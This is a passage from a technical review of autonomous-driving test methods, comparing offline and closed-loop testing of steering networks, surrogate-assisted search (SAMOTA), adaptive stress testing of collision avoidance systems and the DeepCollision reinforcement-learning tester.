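When the two kinds of test disagreed, the offline test had almost always missed a failure that the online test found. In the 2021 study, the networks failed 224 of the 270 online tests, and the offline tests missed 150 of those failures, or two thirds. Of the 76 tests with large offline errors, 74 also failed online. The other two were close to both the offline and online limits, and their roads were too short for the car to drift any further.

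The networks were trained in sunshine but also tested in rain, fog and snow, and they failed online in 83% of all scenarios. This makes the 74 failures in 76 scenarios with a large offline error, or 97%, less impressive. The rank correlation between offline error and distance from the lane's centre was below 0.5 for every network, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated.

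### How small errors add up

In one scenario, the network's offline error was below 1° on every image, but in online testing the car strayed more than 1.5 metres from the centre of the lane. Ul Haq and colleagues attribute this to accumulating errors. A simple model of a car shows how quickly the drift grows.

Let $e_i$ be the steering error at step $i$, $d$ the distance the car travels in a step, and $L$ the distance between its axles. For small angles, the car's heading after step $j$ is wrong by

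$$h_j = \frac{d}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{j} e_i,$$

and after $n$ steps the car has drifted sideways by

$$y_n = d\sum_{j=1}^{n} \sin h_j.$$

Steering errors add up to a heading error, which in turn adds up to a drift in position. If a car with 2.5 metres between its axles moves one metre per step and the network always steers 0.5° too far to the left, the heading error grows by 0.2° per step. The drift is 0.19 metres after 10 steps, 0.73 metres after 20 and 1.62 metres after 30, so doubling the distance roughly quadruples the drift. If the errors instead alternate between 0.5° left and 0.5° right, the heading error never exceeds 0.2° and the drift after 30 steps is 5 centimetres. The mean absolute steering error is 0.5° in both cases, a fifth of the offline limit.

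The model leaves out recovery from steering errors. As a real car drifts, the lane markings shift in the image, and a good network steers back. A car leaves its lane when errors build up and the network fails to correct them.

An experiment with newer driving models shows how much the direction of an error matters. In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) took 71 turns that models had failed in closed-loop simulators. They reran each turn and rotated every path the model planned by just enough to cancel the car's current heading error. The typical correction was 0.7° in one simulator and 1.8° in another. The models then passed 36 of the 71 turns, compared with three when the rotations were the same size but in a random direction.

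### Whether offline results can save simulations

Online tests in the steering studies took up to 20 or 30 minutes each, so replacing even some of them with offline tests would have saved time. In the 2021 study, Ul Haq and colleagues looked for conditions under which offline and online tests reliably agree, since a tester could skip the online test whenever those conditions held.

The researchers began with the 90 scenarios and identified the two to six attributes most closely linked to agreement or disagreement for each network. They ran more scenarios to cover combinations of those attributes, then used a rule-learning program to produce if-then rules. They kept simulating scenarios that fitted each rule until they knew its accuracy to within about 10 percentage points. The study's experiments took around 350 hours of simulation and covered more than 700 scenarios.

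The best rule for predicting agreement between offline and online results, for Chauffeur on straight roads with paved surroundings, was right only 71% of the time. One rule for predicting disagreement, for Autumn on curved roads, was right 95% of the time. The rules did not carry over from one network to another. Chauffeur steered so badly on curved roads that both kinds of test often detected the errors, and its rule for those roads predicted agreement with 55% accuracy.

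A tester could still run the scenarios with large offline errors first. In the 2021 data, this would have modestly raised the chance of a failure per simulation, from 83% to 97%, but would not have helped find the 150 failures with small offline errors. It might help more with a network that seldom fails, but the study did not include one. The simulator also has to render each new scenario before a network can be tested on it offline, so offline testing saves the most work when many networks share the same images.

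Ul Haq and colleagues expect offline testing to be enough for a network that only warns the driver and never steers, because its errors cannot build up in this way.

### Simulated images and real ones

Both steering studies relied on simulated images, so Ul Haq and colleagues first checked that the networks performed about as well on these as on real ones. They generated 100 scenarios that resembled the Udacity footage, with sunny weather and similar roads. For 92 of them, they found real footage with a similar sequence of steering angles. They compared each network's average error on the simulated and real images.

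The average difference was 0.7° for Autumn, 0.6° for Komanda and 2.0° for Chauffeur. Differences of up to 2.5° counted as consistent, and by that measure about 96% of the pairs were consistent for Autumn, 97% for Komanda and 66% for Chauffeur. The researchers concluded that simulated images were a reliable substitute.

This standard is generous because the networks' errors on real footage averaged only 0.9° to 1.4°, so a simulated error could be more than double the real one and still count as consistent. Chauffeur's average difference was larger than its average error on the real test images. In all of its inconsistent pairs, the simulated images gave the larger error, which would lead a tester to report too many faults. Ul Haq and colleagues suggest that Chauffeur had overfitted to the texture of real images.

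Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023), in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, objected that matching scenes by steering angle can pair images that look nothing alike, as in one published pair where the real picture has a double yellow line and the simulated one has a broken white line. They instead used CycleGAN, an image-conversion network, to turn real driving images into simulator-style versions of the same scenes. The differences in error were then mostly negligible or small, whereas with the original matching method they were large for the Autumn network in 30 of 31 sequences. This supports using simulated images that show the same scene as a real one, but a tester who invents new scenes has no real picture to start from. How far to trust a simulated violation also depends on the simulator's physics and repeatability.

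### A replication that found agreement

Stocco and colleagues also repeated the comparison between offline and online testing, but did not confirm the disagreement. They criticized the original method for taking its offline images from a drive by the simulator's own autopilot. The autopilot stayed on course, so these images could look quite different from what the camera recorded as the network went wrong. They also criticized the method for averaging the offline score over the entire scenario. If a network is wrong by 0.5° for 57 seconds and then by 10° for the three seconds before the car leaves the road, its average error is just under 1°, so it passes the offline test.

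The experiment used Donkey Car, a small radio-controlled car with a matching simulator, on an 11-metre track. The researchers trained versions of Autumn and Chauffeur to drive the car without failures, then caused failures by adding fog, blur, noise and other distortions to the camera images. For each failure, they examined only the last three seconds, or 63 frames, before the car left the track. As the right steering angle for each frame, they used the human driver's angle from the most similar-looking training image taken on the same part of the track.

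With 18 failing and 18 normal scenarios for each network, offline and closed-loop tests agreed in 94% of cases for Autumn and 100% for Chauffeur in the simulator. With the physical car, they agreed in 83% of cases for Autumn and 86% for Chauffeur. When Stocco and colleagues returned to averaging over the entire scenario, the offline test missed 11 of Autumn's 18 simulated failures and 9 of Chauffeur's 18.

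These results show that averaging hid much of the evidence in the original studies, but not that an offline test could have predicted the failures. The tester can only find the last three seconds before a failure by first running the online test and watching the car fail. The failures also came from distorted images, which tend to produce large errors immediately, while the normal scenarios had no distortions. Telling these two groups apart is easier than detecting a slow drift in a scene that looks ordinary.

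Most of the disagreements with the physical car were false alarms, in which the offline error was large but the car drove safely. Stocco and colleagues examined Autumn's four false alarms and found differences in driving style between the network and the human driver. On one right-hand bend, the human turned the wheel moderately, while the network turned it fully and still made the turn. An offline test has only one correct answer per image, so it counts a safe alternative as an error.

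### Newer driving models

Recent driving models plan a path several seconds ahead instead of giving a single steering angle. Researchers still test them offline by measuring how far the planned path lies from the one a human driver took. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared this distance with results on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 closed-loop routes in CARLA, and found no significant rank correlation across seven models (−0.36, p = 0.43).

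A different offline score did much better. NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark, takes the four-second path that a model plans from one recorded moment and checks it against the recorded traffic. The score is

$$NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,TTC + 2\,C + 5\,EP}{12},$$

where $NC$ measures the avoidance of collisions that are the car's own fault, $DAC$ whether it stays on the road, $TTC$ its safety margin in time, $C$ comfort and $EP$ progress along the route. Because the first two terms multiply the rest, a path that leaves the road scores nothing, however much progress it makes. For eight models, the rank correlation between this score and the closed-loop driving score was 0.90.

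Part of the improvement arises because the score measures collisions and road departures directly instead of treating every difference from the human driver as an error. But the comparison covers only eight models, which differ in their sensors and training data, and a single model's closed-loop score can vary by about five points between runs. The NAVSIM ranking also didn't fully match the closed-loop ranking. SafeDrive (no relation to IEE's system) came third on NAVSIM and fifth in closed-loop driving, despite having the best scores for avoiding collisions and staying on the road. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly, but their explanation is doubtful because the scoring protocol they used for this comparison reports slow driving separately.

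The relationship can reverse for individual measures. *iPad* (2025) compares 20 versions of the iPad driving model, saved at different stages of training. Versions with better overall offline scores tended to drive better in closed loop, but versions with better offline collision scores tended to drive worse. This may be because vehicles in a recording do not react to the ego vehicle. In *DriveE2E* (2025), the model with the largest offline error among five also drove worst in closed loop, but the offline and closed-loop rankings of the other four did not match.

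Models with good offline scores can also fail at ordinary turns. Gao and colleagues tested six leading models on 269 such turns in three simulators rebuilt from recordings of real drives. Four of the models had offline scores from NAVSIM, and 86% to 95% of their plans for NAVSIM's own turns succeeded under a strict rule. In closed loop, under a more lenient rule, the six models completed 36% of the turns on average, and the best result for any model in any simulator was 68%. Replays of the human drives passed on 88% to 100% of the turns. In about nine out of ten failed turns, the car hit no other vehicle, so other traffic was seldom the cause.

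One of their measurements shows the difference between offline and closed-loop tests especially clearly, because it applies the same check to the same model in both. They counted how often a model called garage planned a path that strayed more than a metre from the human driver's route within two seconds. Inside junctions, this happened in 2% to 3% of frames when they placed the car where the human driver had been, and in 12% when the model drove on from positions it had reached by itself. The human recordings did not include the positions where the extra errors occurred, so a more careful offline score based on those recordings could not have revealed them.

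## Replacing most simulations with cheap predictions: SAMOTA

Offline tests of the steering networks missed two thirds of the closed-loop failures, so testers have to run simulations to find such failures. SAMOTA (Surrogate-Assisted Many-Objective Testing Approach) simulates only a few selected scenarios. For the rest, it uses surrogate models, which take little compute to predict the fitness a full simulation would give.

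In the SAMOTA experiment, Ul Haq and colleagues found that MOSA and FITEST completed only about five generations in two hours because each simulation took five to ten minutes. With a surrogate, the search can run hundreds of generations on predictions alone, then simulate only the most useful scenarios.

*Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing* (Nejati, Sorokin and colleagues, 2023) reviews 14 testing methods that use surrogates. Eight of them, including SAMOTA, use surrogates to estimate fitness. The others use them to choose where to search the space of scenarios or which scenarios to start from. SAMOTA's surrogates predict fitness directly from a scenario's settings. Some other methods predict the system's behaviour and calculate fitness from that, so they approximate only the behaviour.

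### One round of the search

SAMOTA starts with six varied scenarios, one per requirement. It simulates them and stores their settings and fitness scores in a database. It keeps an archive of violations, as MOSA and FITEST do. Each round then goes as follows:

1. For every uncovered objective, SAMOTA trains a global surrogate on the whole database.
2. It evolves a population of scenarios, using the surrogates' predictions as fitness.
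3. For every uncovered objective, it simulates the scenario with the best predicted fitness and the scenario with the most uncertain prediction. It adds the results to the database and any violations to the archive.
4. For every objective still uncovered, it takes the best 20% of scenarios in the database, sorts them into clusters of similar scenarios, and trains a local surrogate on each cluster.
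5. It searches each local surrogate separately, simulates the best scenario from each search, and again updates the database and the archive.

SAMOTA repeats the round until time runs out. Only violations observed in simulation enter the archive, so an inaccurate surrogate can waste simulations but cannot add a false violation to the test suite.

A round still takes a long time. With six uncovered objectives, step 3 can require 12 simulations, and step 5 requires six more if each objective has one cluster. The six initial scenarios bring the total to 24 simulations, which take two hours at five minutes each. Rounds get shorter as SAMOTA covers objectives, but a two-hour budget probably allows only a few rounds.

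### Predictions and their uncertainty

Each global surrogate is an ensemble, a group of models that make separate predictions for the same scenario. SAMOTA's ensemble has three members:

- Kriging, also known as Gaussian process regression, estimates a scenario's fitness from the scores of simulated scenarios and gives similar ones more weight. It takes longer to train than the other two.
- Polynomial regression fits a smooth curve or surface to the scores. A few outliers can distort it badly.
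- A radial basis function network is a small neural network with one hidden layer. Each unit in that layer responds most strongly to scenarios near its own centre, and the network adds up the weighted responses.

The ensemble's prediction for scenario $x$ is a weighted sum of its members' predictions:

$$\hat{y}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,\hat{y}_i(x), \qquad w_i = \frac{\left(\sum_{j=1}^{k} e_j\right) - e_i}{(k-1)\sum_{j=1}^{k} e_j}$$

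where $k$ is the number of members and $e_i$ is the error of member $i$ on the training data. The uncertainty is the largest disagreement between any two members:

$$\delta(x) = \max_{i,j} |\hat{y}_i(x) - \hat{y}_j(x)|.$$

If the three errors are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the weights are 0.42, 0.33 and 0.25. If the members then predict 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 for a new scenario, the ensemble's prediction is 0.61 and its uncertainty is 0.5.

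Simulating uncertain scenarios guards against a surrogate that wrongly rates a dangerous region as safe. If SAMOTA simulated only the scenarios predicted to be most dangerous, it would keep collecting data in regions the surrogate already rates as dangerous and might never correct the mistake. Where the ensemble members disagree, at least one must be wrong, so a simulation there is likely to improve the surrogate.

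But disagreement is an imperfect measure of uncertainty, because all three members can make the same wrong prediction. This could easily happen with a requirement that gives only a yes-or-no signal, such as obeying red lights. Until the first violation, every scenario in the database has the same score, so all three members may predict that score everywhere. Another weakness is that the weights depend on each model's training error, so a model that merely memorises its data can get the largest weight.

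### Why clustering helps

A global surrogate tends to miss detail because it has to model the entire space of scenarios, while local surrogates model only the promising areas. SAMOTA groups the good scenarios into clusters and trains one local surrogate per cluster. Earlier optimisation methods either trained a local model around every good scenario, which produced too many models, or trained one model on all the good scenarios together.

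An invented example shows what can go wrong with a single model. A driving system struggles with glare when the sun is low, and the scenarios differ only in the time of day. A score of 1 means a violation. The database contains these results, among others:

| Time of day | 6:00 | 7:00 | 8:00 | 12:00 | 16:00 | 17:00 | 18:00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

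The best 20% of scenarios include the six morning and afternoon ones but not the noon one. A single parabola fitted to those six scenarios peaks at noon, where it predicts 1.10. The search would therefore simulate noon again, even though the database already shows that noon is safe. The model doesn't reflect this result because it is trained only on the best scenarios.

Separate parabolas for the morning and afternoon reach their maximums at 7:30 and 16:30, each with a predicted fitness of 0.84. These predictions are lower than 1.10, but they lead to simulations at times when the car is actually in difficulty.

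SAMOTA finds the clusters with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that groups points lying close together and does not need the number of groups in advance. Each cluster must contain at least five scenarios, more than in the example.

Ul Haq and colleagues tested clustering on a database of 587 simulated scenarios, which covered the combinations of values for any four attributes. They ran the local search 20 times with each type of model, with and without clustering. For each objective, they took the highest fitness any chosen scenario reached in simulation, then averaged across objectives. Clustering gave significantly better results for all three types of model at the 0.01 level.

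| Type of local surrogate | p-value, clustering against one model | Effect size in favour of clustering |
|---|---|---|
| Radial basis function network | 0.001 | 0.78 |
| Polynomial regression | below 0.001 | 0.90 |
| Kriging | 0.003 | 0.76 |

The effect was largest for polynomial regression, the model most sensitive to outliers. With clustering, the three model types did not differ significantly, and the researchers used radial basis function networks in the main experiment.

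The comparison may favour clustering slightly. A local search with several clusters produces several scenarios for each objective, while one with a single model produces only one, and only the best scenario counts towards the score.

### The experiment with Pylot

The main experiment tested Pylot, a modular driving system that uses several DNNs for tasks such as detecting objects and traffic lights. Pylot drove in CARLA, and the testers tried to make it violate the six requirements described earlier. Each scenario specified the road type, the start and end points, the other vehicles and their speed, the density of pedestrians, the trees and buildings, the time of day and the weather.

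Ul Haq and colleagues ran each tester 20 times for two hours. They ran SAMOTA both with an empty database and with a starting database built the same way as the one for the clustering test. The table compares the testers by the share of requirements violated. Effect sizes are for the tester named first, and the significance threshold is 0.0125.

| Comparison | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
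| SAMOTA (empty database) against MOSA | below 0.001 | 0.75 |
| SAMOTA (empty database) against FITEST | 0.002 | 0.74 |
| SAMOTA (empty database) against random testing | below 0.001 | 0.81 |
| SAMOTA (starting database) against MOSA | below 0.001 | 0.77 |
| SAMOTA (starting database) against FITEST | 0.001 | 0.76 |
| SAMOTA (starting database) against random testing | below 0.001 | 0.82 |
| SAMOTA with a starting database against without | 0.210 | 0.56 |
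| MOSA against random testing | 0.229 | 0.56 |
| FITEST against random testing | 0.411 | 0.52 |
| MOSA against FITEST | 0.377 | 0.53 |

Both versions of SAMOTA beat every other tester by a large margin. But on average, every tester found violations of fewer than half of the six requirements, though some of the remaining requirements may be impossible to violate.

The starting database helped SAMOTA find violations faster during the first hour, but the advantage had disappeared after 80 minutes. With an empty database, SAMOTA initially did worse than MOSA but had overtaken it by 80 minutes. The slow start is unsurprising, because SAMOTA's first surrogates have only six scenarios to learn from. Even a degree-two polynomial with ten variables has 66 coefficients, far more than six scenarios can determine.

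At five minutes per simulation, building a database of 587 scenarios would take about 49 hours, which is hard to justify for a temporary advantage in a two-hour search. Starting from a database makes more sense when a company already has records from earlier tests.

The experiment shows that the whole method works better than testers without surrogates, but not how much each part contributes. Ul Haq and colleagues did not run a version without local search or one that skipped the uncertain scenarios. They also tested only one driving system in one simulator.

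### Why MOSA and FITEST did no better than random testing

Ul Haq and colleagues attribute the weak results of MOSA and FITEST to the small number of generations they completed. In the same two hours, SAMOTA ran more than 800 generations, nearly all of them on predictions. Each local search in the clustering test ran for 200 generations, so six searches would give 1,200. The count of more than 800 therefore reflects how much searching the surrogates made possible, while the two-hour limit still restricted the number of actual simulations.

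Two earlier experiments support this explanation. In the offline tests of the key-point network, the same two algorithms easily beat random search, and a two-hour run allowed roughly 28 generations. In the FITEST experiment, the full set of objectives gave better results only from the third hour, so two hours may have been too short for evolution to have an effect.

The MORLOT experiment is harder to explain this way. Given four hours, MOSA and FITEST again failed to beat random testing, and on one of the three roads MOSA did significantly worse (p = 0.009, with an effect size of only 0.19). A shortage of generations could explain why MOSA did no better than random testing, but not why it did worse. Ul Haq and colleagues suggest that the search space was too large, since the scenarios could change at every step. MOSA may also have used its few simulations on variants of poor scenarios while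 random testing tried more varied ones.

Ul Haq and colleagues expect the gap between SAMOTA and both MOSA and FITEST to narrow with a much longer time budget, but they consider such budgets unrealistic. That depends on the setting, because the FITEST experiment used 12-hour runs, which a company could leave going overnight.

A replication of another method, NSGAII-DT, gives some idea of what happens over longer searches. Several of FITEST's developers published NSGAII-DT in 2018. It uses decision trees to find regions of the scenario space with many failures, then runs NSGA-II inside them. Nejati and colleagues tested it on an automated parking system whose simulations took 19 seconds each, so a five-hour run had time for about 1,000. NSGAII-DT at first had a better hypervolume (a measure of how good and varied a search's best compromises are) than ordinary NSGA-II, but NSGA-II eventually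 caught up.

NSGAII-DT still found 2.7 times as many distinct failures as NSGA-II in the replication, compared with 1.8 times in the original study. But both studies counted two failures as distinct if they differed in even one input value, so many could have been near-copies of the same crash. The evidence for SAMOTA is also indirect, because NSGAII-DT uses its trees to choose where to search and still simulates every scenario it evaluates.

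### Scenes that change during the run

SAMOTA sets each scenario before the simulation starts. Pedestrians and other cars can move during the run, but SAMOTA cannot change the scenario in response to what the ego vehicle does.

In principle, a scenario could include a long list of changes planned in advance, but in the MORLOT experiments the list could contain up to 2,500 actions. Earlier research had tested the optimisation methods behind SAMOTA on problems with up to 30 variables, and a four-hour search provides only about 48 examples to learn from. Ul Haq and colleagues judged it unrealistic to expect accurate surrogates for such long inputs and left SAMOTA out of the comparison, so the MORLOT results do not show which of the two testers is better.

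One way to handle longer runs is to predict them step by step. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which shares the author Lionel Briand with SAMOTA, does this for agents trained by reinforcement learning. It trains a world model, a network that predicts what the agent will do next and how its surroundings will respond. Given a test's starting conditions, DreamTest generates several imagined runs and estimates how likely the test is to end in failure. A simulator then checks the most promising tests.

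Xu and colleagues compared DreamTest with surrogates that predict the outcome directly from the starting conditions. With the same number of simulator checks, the best pairings of DreamTest with a search algorithm found 29% more new failures in a parking task, 22% more with a simulated humanoid robot and 79% more with Donkey Car. But DreamTest needs a step-by-step log of the agent's training, which an outside supplier might not share. It also predicts what follows from fixed starting conditions, so it does not choose new scene changes during the run.

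The DreamTest study also suggests a risk in starting SAMOTA with old test results. The parking agent failed in 2.6% of the runs in its training log. When Xu and colleagues repeated most of these runs with the fully trained agent, it failed in only 1.4% of them. A database from an earlier version of a driving system could likewise direct the search towards faults that engineers have already fixed.

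### Later tests of surrogates

Ul Haq and colleagues won a Distinguished Paper Award for SAMOTA at ICSE 2022, a leading software engineering conference. No independent team appears to have published a replication of the experiment. A public code package, *Replication of "(ICSE 22) Efficient Online Testing for DNN-based Systems"*, adapts SAMOTA and competing methods to run on a newer operating system but includes no results. Later studies have mostly tested other surrogate designs.

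*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) compared full simulation with a surrogate that predicts fitness and is simpler than SAMOTA's. The search accepted a prediction only if it was clearly a pass or a fail, allowing for the surrogate's usual error. Otherwise, it ran the full simulation. The experiments tested two driving systems in three kinds of scenario, with six runs for each method. The table gives the average number of confirmed failures per run.

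| Scenario | Full simulation only | With a surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian crosses in front of the car | 76.2 | 164.0 |
| Another car cuts in | 128.7 | 87.7 |
| The car changes lanes on a highway | 16.2 | 36.5 |

In the cut-in scenario, the search evaluated more than twice as many candidates with the surrogate, but only about 10% of them were failures, compared with 40% under full simulation. The extra speed did not make up for the poorer choice of candidates. A third method, which chose between a fast simulator and a detailed one for each scenario, found on average 1.6 times as many failures as the surrogate.

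The failures found with the surrogate were also less varied. Sorokin and colleagues grouped all the failures by how the vehicles had moved. In the pedestrian scenario, the surrogate's failures fell into only 11% of the groups, compared with 60% for full simulation, even though the surrogate found more than twice as many failures. In the cut-in scenario, the figures were 17% and 83%. This lack of variety matters less for SAMOTA, which looks for only one violation per requirement.

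Surrogates would save more time if testers could reuse them. Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026), in *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, tried reusing one for drones, which the SAMOTA study had proposed as a next subject. They simulated 2,716 random arrangements of two obstacles along one straight flight path and used the results to train and validate a neural network that predicts how close the drone will come to an obstacle. To test a different mission, they shifted and rotated one stretch of its route to line up with the original path, so that the same network could rank new arrangements of obstacles.

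On average, 42% of the tests chosen this way brought the drone within 1.5 metres of an obstacle, compared with about 10% of the random tests used for training. But the predictions transferred poorly between missions with different kinds of flight path. The network's inputs describe only the obstacles, not the speed or heading at which the drone enters a stretch of route, and these can differ even when two stretches have identical geometry.

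## Reinforcement learning aimed at one kind of failure: adaptive stress testing and DeepCollision

MOSA, FITEST and SAMOTA fix a scenario before the simulation starts. Suppose a pedestrian is due to step out four seconds into a run, but the car has already slowed by then. The search gets back only how close the two came, and has to try a different moment in the next run. A reinforcement learner can observe the car slowing down and keep the pedestrian at the kerb until the car speeds up again.

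A fixed list of changes can describe any crash that step-by-step control produces, because the tester can save every change it made and a deterministic simulator will reproduce the crash from that list. Step-by-step control helps in finding the list. If an evolutionary search alters an early change, the later ones take effect in a different situation and may no longer suit it, whereas a reinforcement learner chooses each later change to suit the situation that has arisen.

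### Near collisions between aircraft

Adaptive stress testing (AST) began in aviation. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2015), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, tested a prototype of ACAS X, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They counted a failure when two aircraft came within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. Sensor noise and pilots' reaction times make it impossible to rule out such failures, so the researchers looked for the most likely path to one. Their reward at each step was

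$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if a failure occurs} \\ -\infty & \text{if the run ends without a failure} \\ \log P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t) & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

where $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t)$ is the probability of moving from the current state to the next. The probabilities came from a statistical model of how pilots fly, derived from radar records.

The agent is trained to maximise the sum of its rewards, and a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product. The total reward for a path that ends in failure is therefore the logarithm of that path's probability. If three steps have probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2, the path has a probability of 0.05 and scores −3.0. A path with steps of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01 has a probability of 0.0081 and scores −4.8, so training favours the first path.

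The infinite penalty gave a near miss the same score as a run in which the aircraft stayed miles apart, so the search was little better than random sampling. Lee and colleagues replaced this penalty with a large finite one that grew with the distance between the aircraft at their closest point.

ACAS X came as a compiled program that hid its internal state from this tester. At each step, the tester chose a seed, the number that determines what a random number generator produces. The same list of seeds always led to the same situation, so the tester could use that list in place of the state. It chose seeds using Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible choices, tries random continuations from its branches, and returns most often to the branches with the best results.

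The search found near collisions in 18% of two-aircraft encounters and 25% of three-aircraft encounters. In one near collision, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded to an instruction to climb, so the climb began from below the other aircraft. In another, three aircraft received conflicting messages and all followed the same climb rate. The ACAS X team already knew about this fault and was working on it.

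*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) reports that random sampling found no near collisions in the same computing time as the tree search. The researchers also judged many of the failures found by the tree search to be extremely rare in real flight. The most likely failure from a given starting position can still be very unlikely, and the search may miss a more likely one.

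### A car at a pedestrian crossing

Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the method to a simulated car approaching a crossing at about 25 mph. At each step, the tester set each pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of that pedestrian's position and speed. The reward became

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the car hits a pedestrian} \\ -10000 - 1000 \times \text{DIST} & \text{if the run ends without a collision} \\ -\log(1 + M) & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

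DIST is the final distance between the car and the closest pedestrian. The fixed penalty of 10,000 makes even an unlikely collision score better than a miss, and the distance term guides the agent towards collisions early in training. $M$, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far the tester's action is from the mean action in the pedestrian model, relative to how much each value normally varies. In the mean action, the pedestrian keeps walking at the same speed in the same direction, and there is no measurement error. An action that differs from the mean only in one value, by two standard deviations, has $M = 2$ and receives a penalty of $\log 3$, or about 1.1.

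The last term stands in for the logarithm of the probability, but it can rank paths differently. Under the bell-curve model that Koren and colleagues used for pedestrians, each action lowers the logarithm of the probability by $M^2/2$. One action with $M = 10$ therefore lowers it by 50, while ten actions with $M = 1$ lower it by 5 in total. Under $-\log(1+M)$, the penalty is only 2.4 for the single extreme action and 6.9 for the ten mild ones. The tester can thus choose one violent swerve over a series of small movements that is far more likely under the model.

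Koren and colleagues compared tree search with deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network chose the actions. The network received the pedestrians' positions and speeds relative to the car, while the tree search again used only its past seeds. In the table, a reward closer to zero means a more likely collision under the tester's formula. The figures in brackets exclude the penalty for sensor noise, which the tree search could not reduce to exactly zero.

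| Starting positions | Steps per tree search | Tree search reward | Steps for deep learning | Deep learning reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, near the car's lane | 4.9 million | −131 (−71) | 800,000 | −62 |
| One pedestrian, two metres further back | 18,500 | −38 (−15) | 800,000 | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians, on opposite sides | 16.1 million | −161 (−104) | 1 million | −52 |

Deep learning found more likely collisions in all three cases, but its speed advantage is less clear. Koren and colleagues multiplied the average number of steps per tree search by 100, to account for the repeated runs a reliable result needs, and concluded that deep learning needed less than 1% as many steps. In the second case, however, the figure is 43% even after that multiplication. A single tree search was much faster there because the pedestrian was already on course to meet the car, so the tester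 had little to do.

The experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of seeing the state, because the two methods also chose their actions differently. Its step counts would also be too high for a slow simulator. Runs in the MORLOT experiments had up to 2,500 steps and took about five minutes each, so a million steps would need at least 400 such runs, or about 33 hours.

Neither ACAS X nor this car relied on a DNN. The car followed a formula for keeping a safe distance, which its designers had adapted to treat a pedestrian in the road like a vehicle in front. But AST needs only a simulator, and *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) shows how to apply it to a neural network that balances a pole on a moving cart. That paper treats distance terms as optional hints, and *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (2020) presents a version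 for cars that doesn't use them.

### Collisions the car could not have prevented

In two of the three crossing cases, Koren and colleagues blamed the pedestrian, who had turned towards the car, so these collisions revealed no fault for an engineer to repair. In the third, the car was at fault because it ignored pedestrians until they were in the road and then had too little time to stop. The likelihood term had not removed the two unhelpful cases, since a collision can be fairly likely and still be the pedestrian's fault.

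Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, changed the definition of a failure. They used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal driving rules that gives minimum safe distances and the proper response when a gap becomes too small. With their settings, a car travelling at 11.2 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle must be able to brake at 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity. It needs

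$$\frac{11.2^2}{2 \times 0.7 \times 9.8} \approx 9.1 \text{ metres}$$

to stop. If it gets closer than the safe distance both lengthwise and sideways, RSS requires a response such as braking, and each time step without the proper response counts as improper.

A collision now earned the top reward only if the share of improper steps exceeded a chosen threshold. For runs without such a collision, Corso and colleagues replaced the distance term with one based on the same share, because they expected improper driving to lead to collisions. The published formula subtracts this term, which would discourage the behaviour they were looking for, so the minus sign is probably a misprint.

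They trained one tester with each reward and sampled 1,000 sequences of actions from each. With the original reward, the car was not at fault in the most common type of collision. In one example, a pedestrian walked into the side of the car as it passed. With the RSS reward, the car had driven improperly in every collision, and in most of them it had done so for more than a quarter of the run. In one collision, sensor noise caused the car to drive straight into a pedestrian who had walked out in front of it.

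Blame is only a rough guide to whether a collision was avoidable. A cautious driver might slow down for someone standing at the kerb and avoid a collision for which the car would not be to blame under RSS. The 2018 study by Lee and colleagues offers another kind of evidence. It simulated ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, side by side and rewarded the tester when one failed and the other did not. If only one system fails, the near collision was probably avoidable. From 2,700 starting positions, the tester found 10 from which only ACAS X failed and, in a separate search, 22 from which only TCAS failed. The comparison is not exact, because random events can differ between the two simulations once the aircraft start to behave differently.

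### DeepCollision

DeepCollision uses reinforcement learning to test a complete driving system. Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Configurations of Operating Environment of Autonomous Vehicles to Maximize their Collisions*, used it to test Baidu's Apollo in the LGSVL simulator. It trains a DQN whose reward depends on the estimated probability of a collision. It aims to maximise collisions, whereas AST looks for the most likely one.

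At each step, the DQN observes the state and chooses a change to the scene, such as light rain or a different time of day. The car then drives on for a fixed period before the tester calculates the reward. The software has 52 commands for changing the scene and reading its state. Some commands can produce several changes because they take a setting, such as the level of rain.

The project's documentation, in the software index Ecosyste.ms, lists 12 numbers in the state. There are three each for the car's position and orientation, and one each for speed, rain, fog, wetness, time of day and the traffic signal. None of them gives the position of another vehicle or a pedestrian. The same 12 numbers could therefore describe an empty road or one with a pedestrian just ahead, even though the best next change would differ.

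Lu and colleagues trained four DeepCollision models and compared them with random testing and a greedy tester, which chooses whatever gives the best immediate result. DeepCollision was significantly better at causing collisions than either. Its advantage over the greedy tester suggests that planning several changes ahead helps. The best interval between changes depended on the road layout.

*DeepQTest* (Lu, Yue and colleagues, 2023), a later tester, added real weather data from San Francisco and restricted where objects could appear to make scenes more realistic. It also compared rewards based on the time left before a collision, the distance to obstacles, and jerk (how abruptly the car's acceleration changes). Each combination of reward and weather condition needed its own trained model, so three rewards and four conditions required 12 models.

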